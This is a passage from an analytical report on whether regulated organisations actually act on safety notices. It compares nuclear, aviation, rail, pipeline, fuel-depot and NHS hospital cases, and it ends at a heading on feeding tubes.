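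Riley (2008), in *Generic Letter (GL) 2008-01*, wrote to utilities for the Nuclear Energy Institute in March. The letter listed recommended activities, included a template for the three-month letter, and promised another for the full reply. Meyer and Rowan would expect such templates, which do make it easier for a plant to sound thorough. But Riley also told utilities that a rigorous evaluation and detailed walkdowns were necessary. In a walkdown, engineers follow the pipes through the building and compare them with the drawings, so they could find problems the drawings don't show. He added that the guidance was not mandatory and left each utility to decide what its plant needed.

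### What the replies and inspections turned up

Jackson (2015), chief of the NRC branch that ran the follow-up, reported the results in *Gas Management Action Plan Update*. From the replies, staff learned that many plants' safety documents described the systems as full of water, and that some plants' required tests covered only part of the systems. They also learned that some licensees treated large amounts of gas as normal and did not record them, even when the amount clearly mattered for safety.

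At one site with two reactors, inspectors found a licensee document that listed 39 discoveries of gas. More generally, Jackson reported that discoveries of gas pockets, and plants' responses to them, increased significantly after the NRC began to pursue the issue. He took this as a sign that licensees now recognised the danger. Anyone who reads the 60 earlier events as a failure of the notices has to explain why more discoveries after 2008 should count as a success. The best reason is that the letter required every plant to search within the same few months, so findings would be expected to rise if many plants had the fault and had not been looking properly.

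The first replies were made under oath but were incomplete. NRC staff first checked whether each contained enough information to review, and in May 2009 they issued guidance to clarify what they needed. By the end of 2010 they had finished their first full reviews and sent out requests for more information. The last answers arrived in May 2011, and the NRC closed the letter that July, three and a half years after issuing it.

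The NRC therefore also sent inspectors and instructed them to check selectively that a plant's documents, equipment and actions matched what the licensee had written. This is about as close as a regulator's routine work comes to testing the quality of a search, but the inspectors were still comparing the plant with the operator's own account. Confirming that a plant checked every place on its list does not show that the list left nothing out. The inspections were not essentially complete until 2015.

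Jackson judged that licensees had inadequately addressed gas despite the long series of publications, and that this changed around 2008. He attributed the change to plant shutdowns caused by gas, industry workshops, inspections, the generic letter, and a report on the same subject that INPO, the industry's own body, had issued two days before the letter. The effect of requiring replies therefore cannot be separated from the effects of the other events in those months. The shutdowns may have had the largest effect, since they showed operators how serious the consequences of gas could be. The letter, however, required every plant to answer, including those whose operators the shutdowns had not alarmed.

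Lochbaum thought the letter had succeeded, and his praise carries some weight because he usually wrote about how things go wrong for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He reported that after nine months some plants had nearly solved the problem while others were still working on it, and that the NRC then made sure they all finished. He also noted that the industry went beyond a literal reading of the letter by voluntarily reviewing systems outside its scope, although this extra work also made the plants' power production more reliable.

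Some problems remained after the letter. In 2010 the industry proposed changes to the plants' licence conditions. NRC staff concluded that these would replace the requirement to check for gas with explanatory text and a programme described elsewhere, and they rejected the proposal in 2011. They later accepted a revised version, which licensees could adopt voluntarily, and were prepared to consider another generic letter if too few did. The industry had also offered a voluntary solution after Oconee, but this time the NRC tracked which licensees had adopted it.

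### What operators already knew after Byron

After the Byron fault in 2012, the NRC followed its information notice with a bulletin only five months later, so the notice did not act alone for long. The records still contain a clue to what the notice had achieved. On 21 August 2012, 25 days after the bulletin and more than two months before replies were due, the NRC met industry representatives to discuss the bulletin's questions. *Summary of August 21, 2012, Public Meeting on Bulletin 2012-01* (Som, 2012) records that the industry already expected most plants to answer "No" when asked whether their protection would detect the fault.

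So at least some engineers had a good idea of the answer before the bulletin required one. They may have checked after the March notice, or after Exelon, which ran Byron, gave a presentation on the failure later that month. They may also have known how such relays are usually wired. Either way, the NRC learned the answer only because it asked. Replies to the bulletin showed that no operating plant was designed to detect the fault and respond automatically, according to NRC's *Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 27, 2013* (2013).

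The agency also asked licensees whose safety buses were not normally powered by the grid to explain how their tests would verify that an open phase is detected. A licensee whose tests measured only voltage could not answer satisfactorily. A regulator can thus ask whether a check would have revealed the fault.

Basturescu (2013), in *Summary of February 28, 2013, Public Meeting on Bulletin 2012-01*, reported on plants' progress by the following winter. A few had installed new relays and were evaluating them, while others were considering how to adapt their existing relays. NRC staff told the meeting that they had not known of the weakness until Byron, although for at least four years they had held the reports on lines that had failed unnoticed. Staff had evidently not concluded from these reports that a plant's protection might fail to react, so they could not have warned operators about it.

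The replies showed that the weakness existed but did not settle what the rules required operators to do about it. In March 2014 NEI argued that the rules for protection systems did not apply to the new detection equipment. In November the NRC replied with four functional requirements that a solution should meet.

Replies about relays are easier to trust than replies about gas in pipes, because a relay's wiring stays the same until someone changes it and a reviewer can check the reply against a drawing. Gas can return every time a crew drains a pipe, so a reply that was accurate when written may be wrong a few months later.

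### Fuel depots after Buncefield

On 11 December 2005 a series of explosions destroyed most of the Buncefield oil depot at Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The blasts and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, according to *Buncefield response* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In February 2006 HSE issued a safety alert to operators of large fuel storage sites. It warned that a very large fuel leak could cause an explosion worse than anyone had planned for, as IFSEC Insider's *Buncefield investigation issues safety alert to fuel storage sites* reported at the time.

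HSE asked operators to review their sites and report the outcome by Easter 2006, about two months later. It also told them that inspectors would visit every site the alert covered to confirm how tanks were being used and review the safeguards. UKOPA (2006), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, described each step of the plan. The alert falls between an advisory and a required-response notice, because HSE asked for the report but apparently did not compel it. However, the chance of an audit in the decision rule was close to one, so an operator that claimed a review it had not done could expect an inspector to ask about it.

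In its first results, HSE reported that compliance with current standards was generally good at sites similar to Buncefield, with five cases below standard that the industry and regulators had acted to put right. In the same announcement, which JOIFF's *Incident Report* reproduced for industrial fire crews, HSE added that the Environment Agency had begun to find deficiencies through separate inspections. These concerned environmental awareness and bunding, the walls around a tank that are meant to hold a spill. The agency may have found faults that operators had overlooked in their reviews, or it may have looked at matters that operators did not think the alert covered.

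The finding of good compliance was also limited because the standards were under review, and a regulator that asks only about compliance will not learn of dangers the rules allow. JOIFF's *Buncefield Joint Task group calls for immediate action* (2006) reported that in October a joint task group of the industry and its regulators called for eight immediate actions at major fuel sites and conceded that they would be a significant challenge to the industry. A depot manager could thus have reviewed the site in March, truthfully reported that it met every standard, and still have had a good deal to fix in the autumn.

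In its *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, HSE also advised immediate checks of one make of switch meant to stop tanks from overfilling, because whether the switch worked depended on details of its installation and testing. The alert originally covered switches with one type of internal contact, but in June 2010 HSE amended it to include some with another type. Operators that had checked only the switches in the original alert would then have had to check more, while any that had tested every overfill switch on site would probably have found the problem already.

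### Pipeline records and aviation alerts

The US pipeline regulator also followed a voluntary request with a compulsory one, in this case because Congress required it. In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The operator's records described the pipe there as seamless, but it had a welded seam, which failed. In January 2011 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration issued an advisory bulletin on the records that operators use to justify the pressure in their lines. Operators did not have to reply. A year later a new law required them to verify the records for lines in populated and other sensitive areas, and to report lines with insufficient records. Operators then acknowledged that they did not have these records for some of their pipe.

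Missing records are an unusually good subject for a compulsory reply. An operator can count the miles for which it holds a pressure test record, and an inspector can choose any mile and ask to see the document. An account of how thoroughly somebody looked for gas is much harder to verify. But a record can exist and still be wrong, as the company's record of its pipe at San Bruno was, and an operator that only counted documents could have missed a similar error.

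At the other extreme, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and sends alerts to organisations that could remove the hazard. NASA does not regulate aviation and cannot require answers, but it asks recipients what they did. Recipients choose whether to reply and describe their own conduct, so their answers probably overstate how often an alert leads to action. The most useful question would be whether the work had already started when the alert arrived. A recipient that was already repairing a runway light would report a repair, but the alert would not have caused it. The replies the NRC received about gas have the same weakness, because the agency asked licensees which corrective actions they had found necessary, not what had first prompted them to look.

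## Accident investigations where a warning had already been sent

An operator's reply to a regulator contains only what the operator noticed and chose to report. After a serious accident, investigators can read the operator's internal records, question its staff and trace what happened to a notice. They have done this at a regional airline, a nuclear plant, a passenger railroad and an international airline. In each case, a regulator had already sent out a notice about the hazard.

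### Colgan Air: an alert that left no trace

On 12 February 2009 a turboprop operated by Colgan Air, a US regional carrier, crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010).

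As the aircraft slowed, a device shook the control column to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. The aircraft was not yet close to stalling, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA. The warning came early because the crew had set a switch for icing conditions. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the captain pulled the column back with a force of 37 pounds, and the wing stalled. Each time another device pushed the nose down, he pulled harder, eventually with a force of 160 pounds. The NTSB gave his response as the probable cause of the accident.

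Before joining Colgan, the captain had failed his first attempt at three successive FAA tests, and he told the company about only one of these failures. At Colgan he failed a routine check in 2006 and the test for promotion to captain in 2007. Each time, instructors retrained him on the items he had failed and he passed the retest, but nobody reviewed his record as a whole.

The FAA had already issued a safety alert about airlines judging pilots on the day of the check with little regard to earlier checks. The NTSB had found the same habit after a FedEx landing accident at Memphis in 2003, its chairman Deborah Hersman recalled at a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety* (2010). In May 2005 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require every airline to review the whole history of pilots with repeated failures. The FAA instead issued the alert, which was voluntary,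 in October 2006. It recommended that airlines identify such pilots, review their entire performance history, retrain them where necessary and monitor them afterwards.

Colgan had no formal programme of this kind when the aircraft crashed, and the NTSB found no evidence that the company had acted on this alert or on an earlier one about fatigue and cockpit discipline. The case falls short of even formal compliance, which would have left a log entry.

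If Colgan had seriously tried to follow the alert, it would have found a second weakness, which the FAA had not mentioned. Its electronic training records gave only a basic description of each event, and the company destroyed the detailed paper records after entering them. A manager who wanted to know why the captain had struggled would have had to ask his instructors, some of whom could not remember. The captain's previous airline had kept notes such as "airspeed 10 knots below Vref" (the target landing speed), and investigators learned more from those than from anything at Colgan.

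The FAA's principal inspector for Colgan testified at the NTSB's public hearing in May 2009 that he was not aware of the alert on retraining either, although three weeks earlier the FAA had instructed inspectors to check whether their airlines were following it. The FAA's order on safety alerts encouraged inspectors to pay particular attention to alerts that applied to the operators they oversaw, and it provided for e-mails announcing new alerts to the agency's own offices. But under the order, alerts would not add to inspectors' work. An FAA manager explained at the hearing that this was because inspectors were already heavily tasked.

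The trade association that objected to the wording of the alerts feared that some inspectors might think them binding, according to a trade-press article, AIN's *NATA Says SAFO Should Not Be Mandatory* (2007). But the inspector at Colgan did not know the alert existed. According to an NTSB staff presentation, *FOQA Programs, FAA Oversight, and SAFO Process*, he was also learning the new aircraft type at the same time as the company's pilots and had not recommended a remedial programme.

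#### How many airlines had acted

In December 2007 the NTSB told the FAA it needed to survey all airlines to learn whether they had followed the alert. The FAA ordered the survey in April 2009, after the crash and a further request. It then reported figures on three dates.

| Date | Group | Share with a remedial programme, according to the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2009 | Airlines under the main airline rules | 29 of 82, including 6 of 27 regional airlines |
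| 30 October 2009 | Airlines that also run commuter or charter flights | 2 of 24 |
| 10 December 2009 | Airlines outside an optional advanced training scheme | Two-thirds |
| 27 January 2010 | All airlines | All |

Three years after the alert, about 35% of the main group had the programme the FAA recommended. The alert probably led only some of the 29 to set one up, because the FAA had noted in it that many airlines already retrained weak pilots voluntarily.

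The jump from 35% to 100% in under three months has two possible explanations. Inspectors had begun to ask and Congress was holding hearings, so airlines that had ignored the alert may have hurried to comply, as the decision rule predicts when the chance of an audit rises. The FAA may also have relaxed its criteria, since the "systems" it described in December for managing inexperienced pilots and those with persistent problems could be looser than the steps in the alert. The NTSB wrote that it had not determined how far the airlines' programmes dealt with pilots' deficiencies, and it repeated its 2005 recommendation that the FAA make such programmes compulsory.

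It is much less certain that a programme at Colgan would have prevented the crash. The NTSB did not list its absence among the contributing factors. The captain had passed his checks in 2008, and the examiner for his new aircraft type rated him "well above average" in the simulator, although another instructor found him "very rough" on the controls. A review might have flagged him in 2007 and cleared him before the flight to Buffalo.

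#### The FAA declines to keep track

The NTSB judged the alerts ineffective for safety-critical information, because nobody had to oversee or document what operators did with them. It recommended that the FAA set up a process to document that all operators "have taken appropriate action" on such information, whether it arrived in a safety alert or some other way. An FAA manager had already testified that the agency was considering a new instrument, an "operational directive", which operators would have to follow and inspectors would have to check.

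The FAA at first said it would explore ways to document operators' responses. In its first *Annual Report on Air Carrier Safety Recommendations*, which gives the position at the end of September 2011, it answered that it did not intend to develop its own tracking process, because alerts were meant to spread important information without unduly burdening inspectors. It occasionally assessed what the industry had done about an alert, but this was "not a normal practice".

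As an alternative, the FAA offered a proposed rule on safety management systems, the formal processes airlines use to find and control their own risks. The rule would require airlines to communicate safety information throughout their organisations, and FAA inspectors would check that they did. The FAA classed this as partial adoption of the recommendation. It expected a final rule in 2012 but did not publish one until January 2015.

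A good safety management system would lead an airline to look for hazards before any notice arrived. But an airline can formally comply just by forwarding an alert. An inspector who checks the system will find out whether alerts circulate, but would still have to ask specifically about the alert on retraining pilots to find out whether anyone acted on it.

The FAA continued to issue notices when asked for requirements. In the Colgan report, the NTSB had also asked it to require operators to give pilots explicit guidance against using personal electronic devices in the cockpit. In April 2010 the FAA issued an information notice on cockpit distractions and declared its work on that recommendation complete. The NTSB called this an acceptable alternative. In July 2024 the NTSB (2024) was pressing the FAA for a safety alert to air tour operators on reviewing onboard videos. It evidently still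 sees a use for alerts, as it did in 2010, when it accepted them for routine or initial information. The FAA describes the alerts as "an information tool" on a web page last updated in May 2026.

### Davis-Besse: a programme on paper

The notice in the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was stronger, because operators had to answer it. Plants of this type dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks and dries, the acid forms white crystals, and where it stays wet and concentrated it corrodes ordinary steel. In 1987 staff at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey had found crystals on the lid of the reactor vessel and corrosion pits about 0.4 inches deep beneath them.

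In March 1988 the NRC described this and other cases in Generic Letter 88-05, which required operators of such plants to confirm in writing that they had a programme against boric acid corrosion. The programme had to identify where leaks below the plant's legal limit could still do damage, and include procedures for finding the leaks, examining the steel and preventing a recurrence.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the Davis-Besse reactor head found a cavity beside the nozzle. Acid had dissolved more than six inches of steel, the full thickness of the head. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's pressure, and it was not designed to carry that load. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole in its head.

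An NRC task force of staff who had not been responsible for overseeing the plant reported in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. Plant staff had not properly followed the written procedure for boric acid, and had restarted the reactor after successive refuelling shutdowns with deposits still on the head. Managers had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head that would have let staff inspect and clean it. Inside the containment building, fine rust clogged an air monitor's filters so quickly that staff were changing them every few days, and boric acid coated the air coolers. The leak stayed below the legal limit, like those the 1988 letter concerned.

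Staff had an explanation for each sign. They attributed the deposits to joints above the head, which were known to leak at plants of this design. They also believed that acid on a head at about 600°F would dry out and do little harm. Both beliefs had some basis, as the differences Cook and Woods describe usually do, but staff could have tested them by cleaning the head and inspecting the metal.

This was mainly formal compliance, which the operator had confirmed to the NRC in writing. It also fits decoupling closely, because the procedure existed and the work went on without it. In 1988 the NRC asked for an assurance that a programme existed, which an operator could truthfully give once somebody had written the programme, whereas its 2008 letter on gas in cooling pipes asked for the results of an evaluation.

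The task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to adequately review, assess and follow up relevant operating experience. It also found that the NRC had not connected the facts it had about the plant. For example, inspectors knew about the clogged filters and fouled coolers but did not trace them to the head.

The NRC had also relied on the 1988 letter when it assessed the danger from cracks in the nozzles. In a 1997 generic letter, it said it saw no immediate danger because cracks would leak before a nozzle failed, and staff would notice the leak on their inspection rounds before the head suffered significant damage. Those rounds were part of what operators had promised in reply to the 1988 letter on boric acid. The NRC treated that promise as a working safeguard, although the safeguard was not working at this plant.

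The inspection that exposed the cavity followed another notice that required a response. In August 2001, after engineers found dangerous cracks around nozzles at Oconee, the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators how and when they would inspect theirs. It wanted high-risk plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC, which had drafted an order to shut the plant, settled for mid-February 2002. Some of FirstEnergy's answers about its past inspections were untrue. The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine in 2005, and in 2006 the company paid $28 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors, admitting that employees had knowingly made false statements. The agreed inspection date forced FirstEnergy to examine the reactor head even though its answers had not described it honestly.

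The task force made 51 recommendations. One was that the NRC verify what operators had done about a sample of other important notices, especially those that had asked for programmes. Others led the agency to rebuild how it handles operating experience, which included setting up the Clearinghouse that now sorts incoming events.

### Amtrak: one direction of a curve

In the Philadelphia case, the operator reviewed its own operations and changed its equipment. The earlier accident happened on 1 December 2013, when a train run by Metro-North, a commuter railroad serving New York, entered a 30 mph curve at about 82 mph. The derailment killed four people and injured more than 60, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator.

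The FRA issued an emergency order requiring Metro-North to list every place on its main tracks where the speed limit for passenger trains dropped by more than 20 mph (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013). The railroad also had to modify its signal system to enforce those limits, and to put two qualified employees in charge of trains at major speed restrictions until the signal work was done.

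All other passenger railroads received an advisory, *Operational Tests and Inspections for Compliance with Maximum Authorized Train Speeds* (2013). The U.S. Department of Transportation listed its four recommendations: discuss the derailment with operating employees, instruct staff on the importance of speed limits, evaluate the results of speed tests, and reinforce communication. None of the four involved the signals, so a railroad could have followed them all without learning whether anything would stop a train whose engineer forgot to brake.

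According to accounts that emerged after its own accident, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, went further by changing the signal codes at a sharp curve at Frankford Junction in Philadelphia, where the limit was 50 mph. Westbound trains approached on track with a limit of 110 mph, and a train that entered the curve at that speed would overturn. The new codes made onboard equipment automatically brake a westbound train that failed to slow down. Eastbound trains approached at no more than 80 mph, and Amtrak left that direction unchanged because it calculated that a train could take the curve at that speed without overturning.

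On 12 May 2015 an eastbound train, Amtrak 188, entered the curve at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. The NTSB found, as quoted in SMART Union's *NTSB releases probable cause Amtrak 188 crash*, that the engineer had accelerated after losing track of where he was, probably because an emergency involving another train had diverted his attention. The NTSB also named the lack of positive train control, which enforces speed limits everywhere on a line, as a contributing factor. Congress had required railroads to install the system by the end of that year.

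Amtrak's review was more than a literal check of the advisory, which would have ended with briefings and speed tests. Amtrak looked for the same physical danger on its own line and removed it in one direction. But it asked only whether a train travelling at the approach limit would overturn if the engineer did not brake, which assumes that the engineer makes only one mistake, starting from a legal speed. The weakness behind the Metro-North derailment was broader, since nothing stopped a train from entering a curve too fast, whatever the reason. The Metro-North train had itself exceeded its 70 mph approach limit, so the accident that prompted the review already contradicted Amtrak's assumption.

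The test the FRA had given Metro-North would have caught the gap. At Frankford Junction, the speed limit dropped from 80 to 50 mph for eastbound trains and by 60 mph for westbound trains. Both drops exceeded the test's 20 mph threshold, so the resulting list would have included both directions without any calculation about overturning.

After the derailment the FRA ordered Amtrak to protect eastbound trains at the curve and to survey the rest of its Northeast Corridor for similar drops in the speed limit. The FRA had required such a survey of Metro-North in December 2013, but did not require one of Amtrak until Amtrak had an accident too. It had reason to put Metro-North first, since the railroad had five significant accidents in the ten months to March 2014, according to the NTSB's *Organizational Factors in Metro-North Railroad Accidents* (2014). But requiring the same list from every railroad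 would have taken little work. Each would have had to find the places where the limit dropped sharply, and the FRA could have checked the lists against the timetables.

Amtrak gave its reasons for the eastbound decision after eight people had died, when it had an interest in showing that it had considered the matter carefully. It is also unclear whether the derailment, the order to Metro-North or the advisory prompted Amtrak to act. The advisory is the least likely of the three because it did not mention signals.

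### Ethiopian Airlines: following the directive

In the last case, the notice was binding and the airline that received it followed its wording, but investigators from three countries still disagree about whether it did enough. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and automatic software called MCAS responded by repeatedly turning the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.

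Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. The instructions were for pilots to recognise when the stabiliser was moving by itself, switch off its electric motor and move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit. Neither document named the MCAS software, which most pilots had never heard of. Boeing described it to airlines only some days later.

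Ethiopian Airlines said in March 2019 that it had added the directive to its manuals and procedures and briefed its pilots. On 10 March its Flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from turning the manual trim wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

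Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, and criticised the information and training Boeing provided. On this view, the airline did what the notice asked, but the notice was inadequate.

The NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made. It agreed that MCAS had caused the crash but wanted the crew's handling of the trim and the engine power listed as a cause too. It also proposed, as a contributing factor, the airline's failure to ensure that its crews were ready to respond as the bulletin and the directive described. Both had come out four months before the crash. The NTSB thought a foreign object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators pointed to electrical faults.

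France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, which had read the flight recorders, also thought the Ethiopian report did not analyze the crew's performance enough. It said that the crew's actions and poor coordination had mattered even before MCAS first activated. Both foreign agencies published their comments themselves, after objecting that the Ethiopian report had not properly included them.

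Each of the three had some stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. However, in September 2019 the NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly and correctly to MCAS while several alarms were sounding at once. The French objection is harder to attribute to national interest, although a French company makes the engines jointly with an American one.

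The disagreement is over what an operator should do beyond following the text of a notice. Ethiopian Airlines changed the pages the FAA told it to change and told its pilots about them. An internal review would have meant checking whether its crews could carry out the procedure in the first minutes of a flight with warnings sounding, and the airline could have done that without knowing about MCAS. The procedure could work, since a pilot on the flight before the Lion Air crash had stopped the same fault by switching off the motor. The airline could not have found the underlying weakness, because it was in software that only Boeing and the FAA could examine.

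Like the voltage tests before Byron, a simulator session might have given false reassurance. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected its 737 MAX simulator software, which had not properly reproduced how hard the trim wheel is to turn at high speed. A crew could have practised the drill successfully without learning about the difficulty that the crew of Flight 302 could not overcome.

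The FAA did not expect the notice to be enough. After the Lion Air crash, its staff estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The agency still let the aircraft fly and relied on airlines to prepare their crews while Boeing worked on a fix. A congressional committee made the estimate public in December 2019.

### Why these cases give no rate

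Investigators open files after accidents, so they rarely see a review that worked. If an airline read the FAA's 2006 alert and retrained a weak pilot who then flew safely until retirement, no accident report would record it. Accident files can therefore look the same whether most operators review themselves after an advisory or hardly any do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 operators in each of two industries receive a notice about a fault they all have. In the first industry, 900 find and repair the fault, and 100 only sign for the notice. In the second, 100 repair it and 900 only sign. If 1% of the unrepaired faults lead to an accident, the first industry has one accident and the second has nine. Investigators in both industries will report that every operator they examined had only signed. Their findings differ only in the number of accidents, and when accidents are rare, that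 number is too small and too dependent on luck to show much about how most operators responded.

Davis-Besse shows why cases without accidents matter. After the discovery, the NRC asked the operators of the other 68 plants of the same type about the condition of their vessel heads, and none reported a comparable cavity. They had received the same letter as Davis-Besse in 1988. Most of them may have run real programmes, or their nozzles may not have cracked in the same way. The Davis-Besse investigation cannot show which explanation is right.

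Hindsight also distorts investigation files. Once investigators know what failed, they can search old notices for one that matches, and the match looks obvious. The person who received it saw one notice among hundreds, most of which never mattered. A list of alerts that Colgan had ignored without harm would help show whether the company neglected alerts in general or was unlucky with this one, but the investigators had no reason to compile it.

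A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. Davis-Besse shows that an operator's written assurance does not guarantee a search, and the Amtrak derailment shows that an operator can search and change its equipment without having dealt with the hazard. The cases also suggest that an auditor should ask what the operator assumed when it decided where not to look, and whether anyone had tried the procedure under the conditions in which it would be needed.

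The FAA's survey count of 29 airlines out of 82 is the only figure in the four cases with a proper denominator. Inspectors asked every airline the same question, so the count included airlines that had never had an accident connected with retraining. However, it covers only one alert in one industry and relies on inspectors' judgement of what counted as a programme.

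## Audits of hospitals that had signed off safety alerts

Accident investigators examine only operators that have had an accident. A fairer test is to choose recipients of the same notice regardless of whether they had an accident, and check what each one did. This is possible in England's health service because hospitals must declare whether they have carried out each national safety alert, and researchers can compare those declarations with practice on the wards.

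The Department of Health set up the system in April 2004. The system sends each alert to every NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or other health services) with dates for starting and finishing the work. A liaison officer at the trust acknowledges the alert, decides who should see it, and later records online that the trust has completed the action or that the alert is not relevant. The trust does not have to say what anyone examined or found.

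### The York and Cardiff study

Between April 2006 and July 2007, Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues, from the universities of York and Cardiff, followed eleven alerts from the national system to the bedside. The alerts dated from 2004 to 2006 and covered medicines, medical devices, buildings and catering equipment. A national patient safety research programme commissioned the work, which is reported in *A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines* (2007).

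The team sampled trusts mostly at random, grouping the larger categories by size and region. About a third of the organisations it approached took part: 20 hospital trusts, 15 primary care trusts (which ran community nursing and oversaw family doctors), four ambulance trusts and two mental health trusts. The team carried out 720 interviews. On 170 hospital wards it questioned one member of staff, usually the nurse in charge, for 15 to 20 minutes and then asked to see the equipment and the written policy. It sent a questionnaire to all 561 liaison officers in England, and 343 replied.

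The visits probably made practice look better than it was. The trusts knew which alerts the researchers would ask about, and they chose the wards themselves. Some staff said they had received an alert only in the weeks before the visit, although it was years old. One trust handed out boxes of latex-free equipment the day before the researchers arrived. The trusts had also volunteered, though some did so because they knew their systems were weak. Managers had forgotten some of the work, so their accounts may understate it, but this would not affect the researchers' checks of equipment on the wards.

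### What "complete" meant

In June 2007, an average of 360 out of 394 trusts (91%) had reported in the national database that they had finished, or had nothing to do, for each of 52 alerts due by the end of July. The lowest figure was 257 trusts, for an alert on giving patients the right blood. These alerts were newer than the eleven the team followed, so the entries cannot be matched individually with the ward visits, but they show what the Department of Health could see centrally.

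Trusts meant different things when they recorded an alert as "complete". Most closed an alert once every manager who had received it had replied that it was irrelevant or that they had acted. In some primary care trusts, managers reported what they intended to do. One officer who served several trusts said that one of them closed alerts almost as soon as it had sent them out. In hospitals, one senior manager often answered for many wards without collecting a response from each. Lowson and colleagues warned that the department might take "complete" to mean that all the work was done, when the trust meant only that it had distributed the alert and accepted the need for action.

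Few trusts checked whether staff had carried out the alerts. In the survey, 42% of liaison officers said that nobody independently reviewed their decisions about which alerts were relevant and who should get them, and 32% said that their organisation had never audited whether staff carried out alerts. The second figure is too low, because the interviews showed that many officers took "audit" to mean checking that every manager had replied. Among the trusts it visited, the team found only one hospital trust that had audited whether staff had changed what they did. One primary care trust's committee received a list that included four of the eleven alerts, and its minutes recorded only that a report had been circulated and "This was noted."

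This looks like the decoupling that sociologists describe, but 45 officers told the team they worried about signing off work they could not see. Some did not know whether to close an alert once a plan existed or only once the work was finished.

### What the researchers found, alert by alert

| Alert | What trusts had to do | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate tablets, 2004 | Reduce dosing errors | At least 15 of 19 hospital pharmacies had stopped stocking the stronger tablet |
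| Implanted defibrillators, 2005–06 | Find and review patients with faulty models | All five centres with affected patients had traced them |
| Guedel airways, 2006 | Withdraw a faulty breathing tube | Two of four ambulance trusts acted quickly; a third did not use the product |
| Shower heads, 2006 | Remove fittings that suicidal patients could use | The one mental health trust examined had surveyed its buildings |
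| Radiotherapy data, 2004 | Review how staff enter treatment settings | One of five trusts could document what it did, but all the treatment plans seen had the required signatures |
| Nasogastric tubes, 2005 | Change how nurses check a feeding tube | All 20 hospital trusts claimed to have acted; 49% of ward staff used the recommended test before each feed |
| Latex allergy, 2005 | Protect allergic patients and staff | All ward staff knew of a policy, but 43% could find it |
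| Alcohol hand rub, 2005 | Reduce fire risk | On 60 wards the dispensers broke the guidance, many of them beside electrical sockets |
| Heated food trolleys, 2005 | Inspect plugs and cables more often | Seven hospital trusts showed their test records, and four were up to date |
| Electric beds, 2005 | Prevent crushing by foot controls | 27 of 63 community nurses did nothing, though many trusts did not use these beds |
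| Needle-free connectors, 2005 | Follow new instructions for use | Three of 20 hospital trusts acted |

Trusts did best where one specialist controlled the item. Methotrexate is a drug for arthritis and some other conditions, and patients can easily overdose if they confuse the 2.5 mg and 10 mg tablets. Hospital pharmacists led the response in every trust and could stop buying the 10 mg tablet. By one count in the study 15 of 19 trusts had done so, and by another 17 had. Some kept it for cancer patients, who need higher doses. In terms of the decision rule, the change took little effort and was easy to check.

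The same alert worked less well outside the hospital. Six of 14 pharmacy advisers in primary care said that both strengths were still in use, and one described returning to a family doctor's surgery that had stopped prescribing the stronger tablet and then started again. Staff at one hospital knew of a patient whose community pharmacist had supplied 10 mg tablets instead of 2.5 mg ones. The patient had taken seven a week, four times the intended dose, for some time.

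Cardiology departments were also clearly responsible for implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. Some models had faulty batteries or other parts. The departments had lists of patients and the manufacturers had serial numbers, so staff could match them, although this took a long time where the records were on paper. Affected patients came in for review between one day and six weeks after the alert. One centre had more than 100 affected patients, almost half of its implant patients.

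#### An alert that trusts screened out

Needle-free connectors are small valves that let a nurse attach a syringe to a drip without a needle. In May 2005 the medical devices regulator warned that manufacturers had changed their instructions, especially on how long a connector could stay in use. Most hospital trusts marked the alert as irrelevant, but 63% of the ward managers interviewed used the connectors.

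The liaison officers and nurses had no shared name for the device. Nurses called it a bung or used a brand name, and few recognised the term in the alert. The regulator had also not said clearly that misuse could cause infection. In one of the three trusts that acted, a purchasing manager who was a former nurse recognised the device and told the liaison officer to send the alert out widely. The officers had wrongly judged that the alert did not apply, as the imagined reviewer did with Byron's fault, but they had less excuse because one question to a ward would have prevented the mistake.

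The wards had no other way to find out, because the supply service delivered the valves loose in plastic containers and the instructions were apparently thrown away with the empty boxes. The researchers found the instructions on only one ward, which had ordered a full box, and the staff there had never heard of the alert.

#### Feeding tubes

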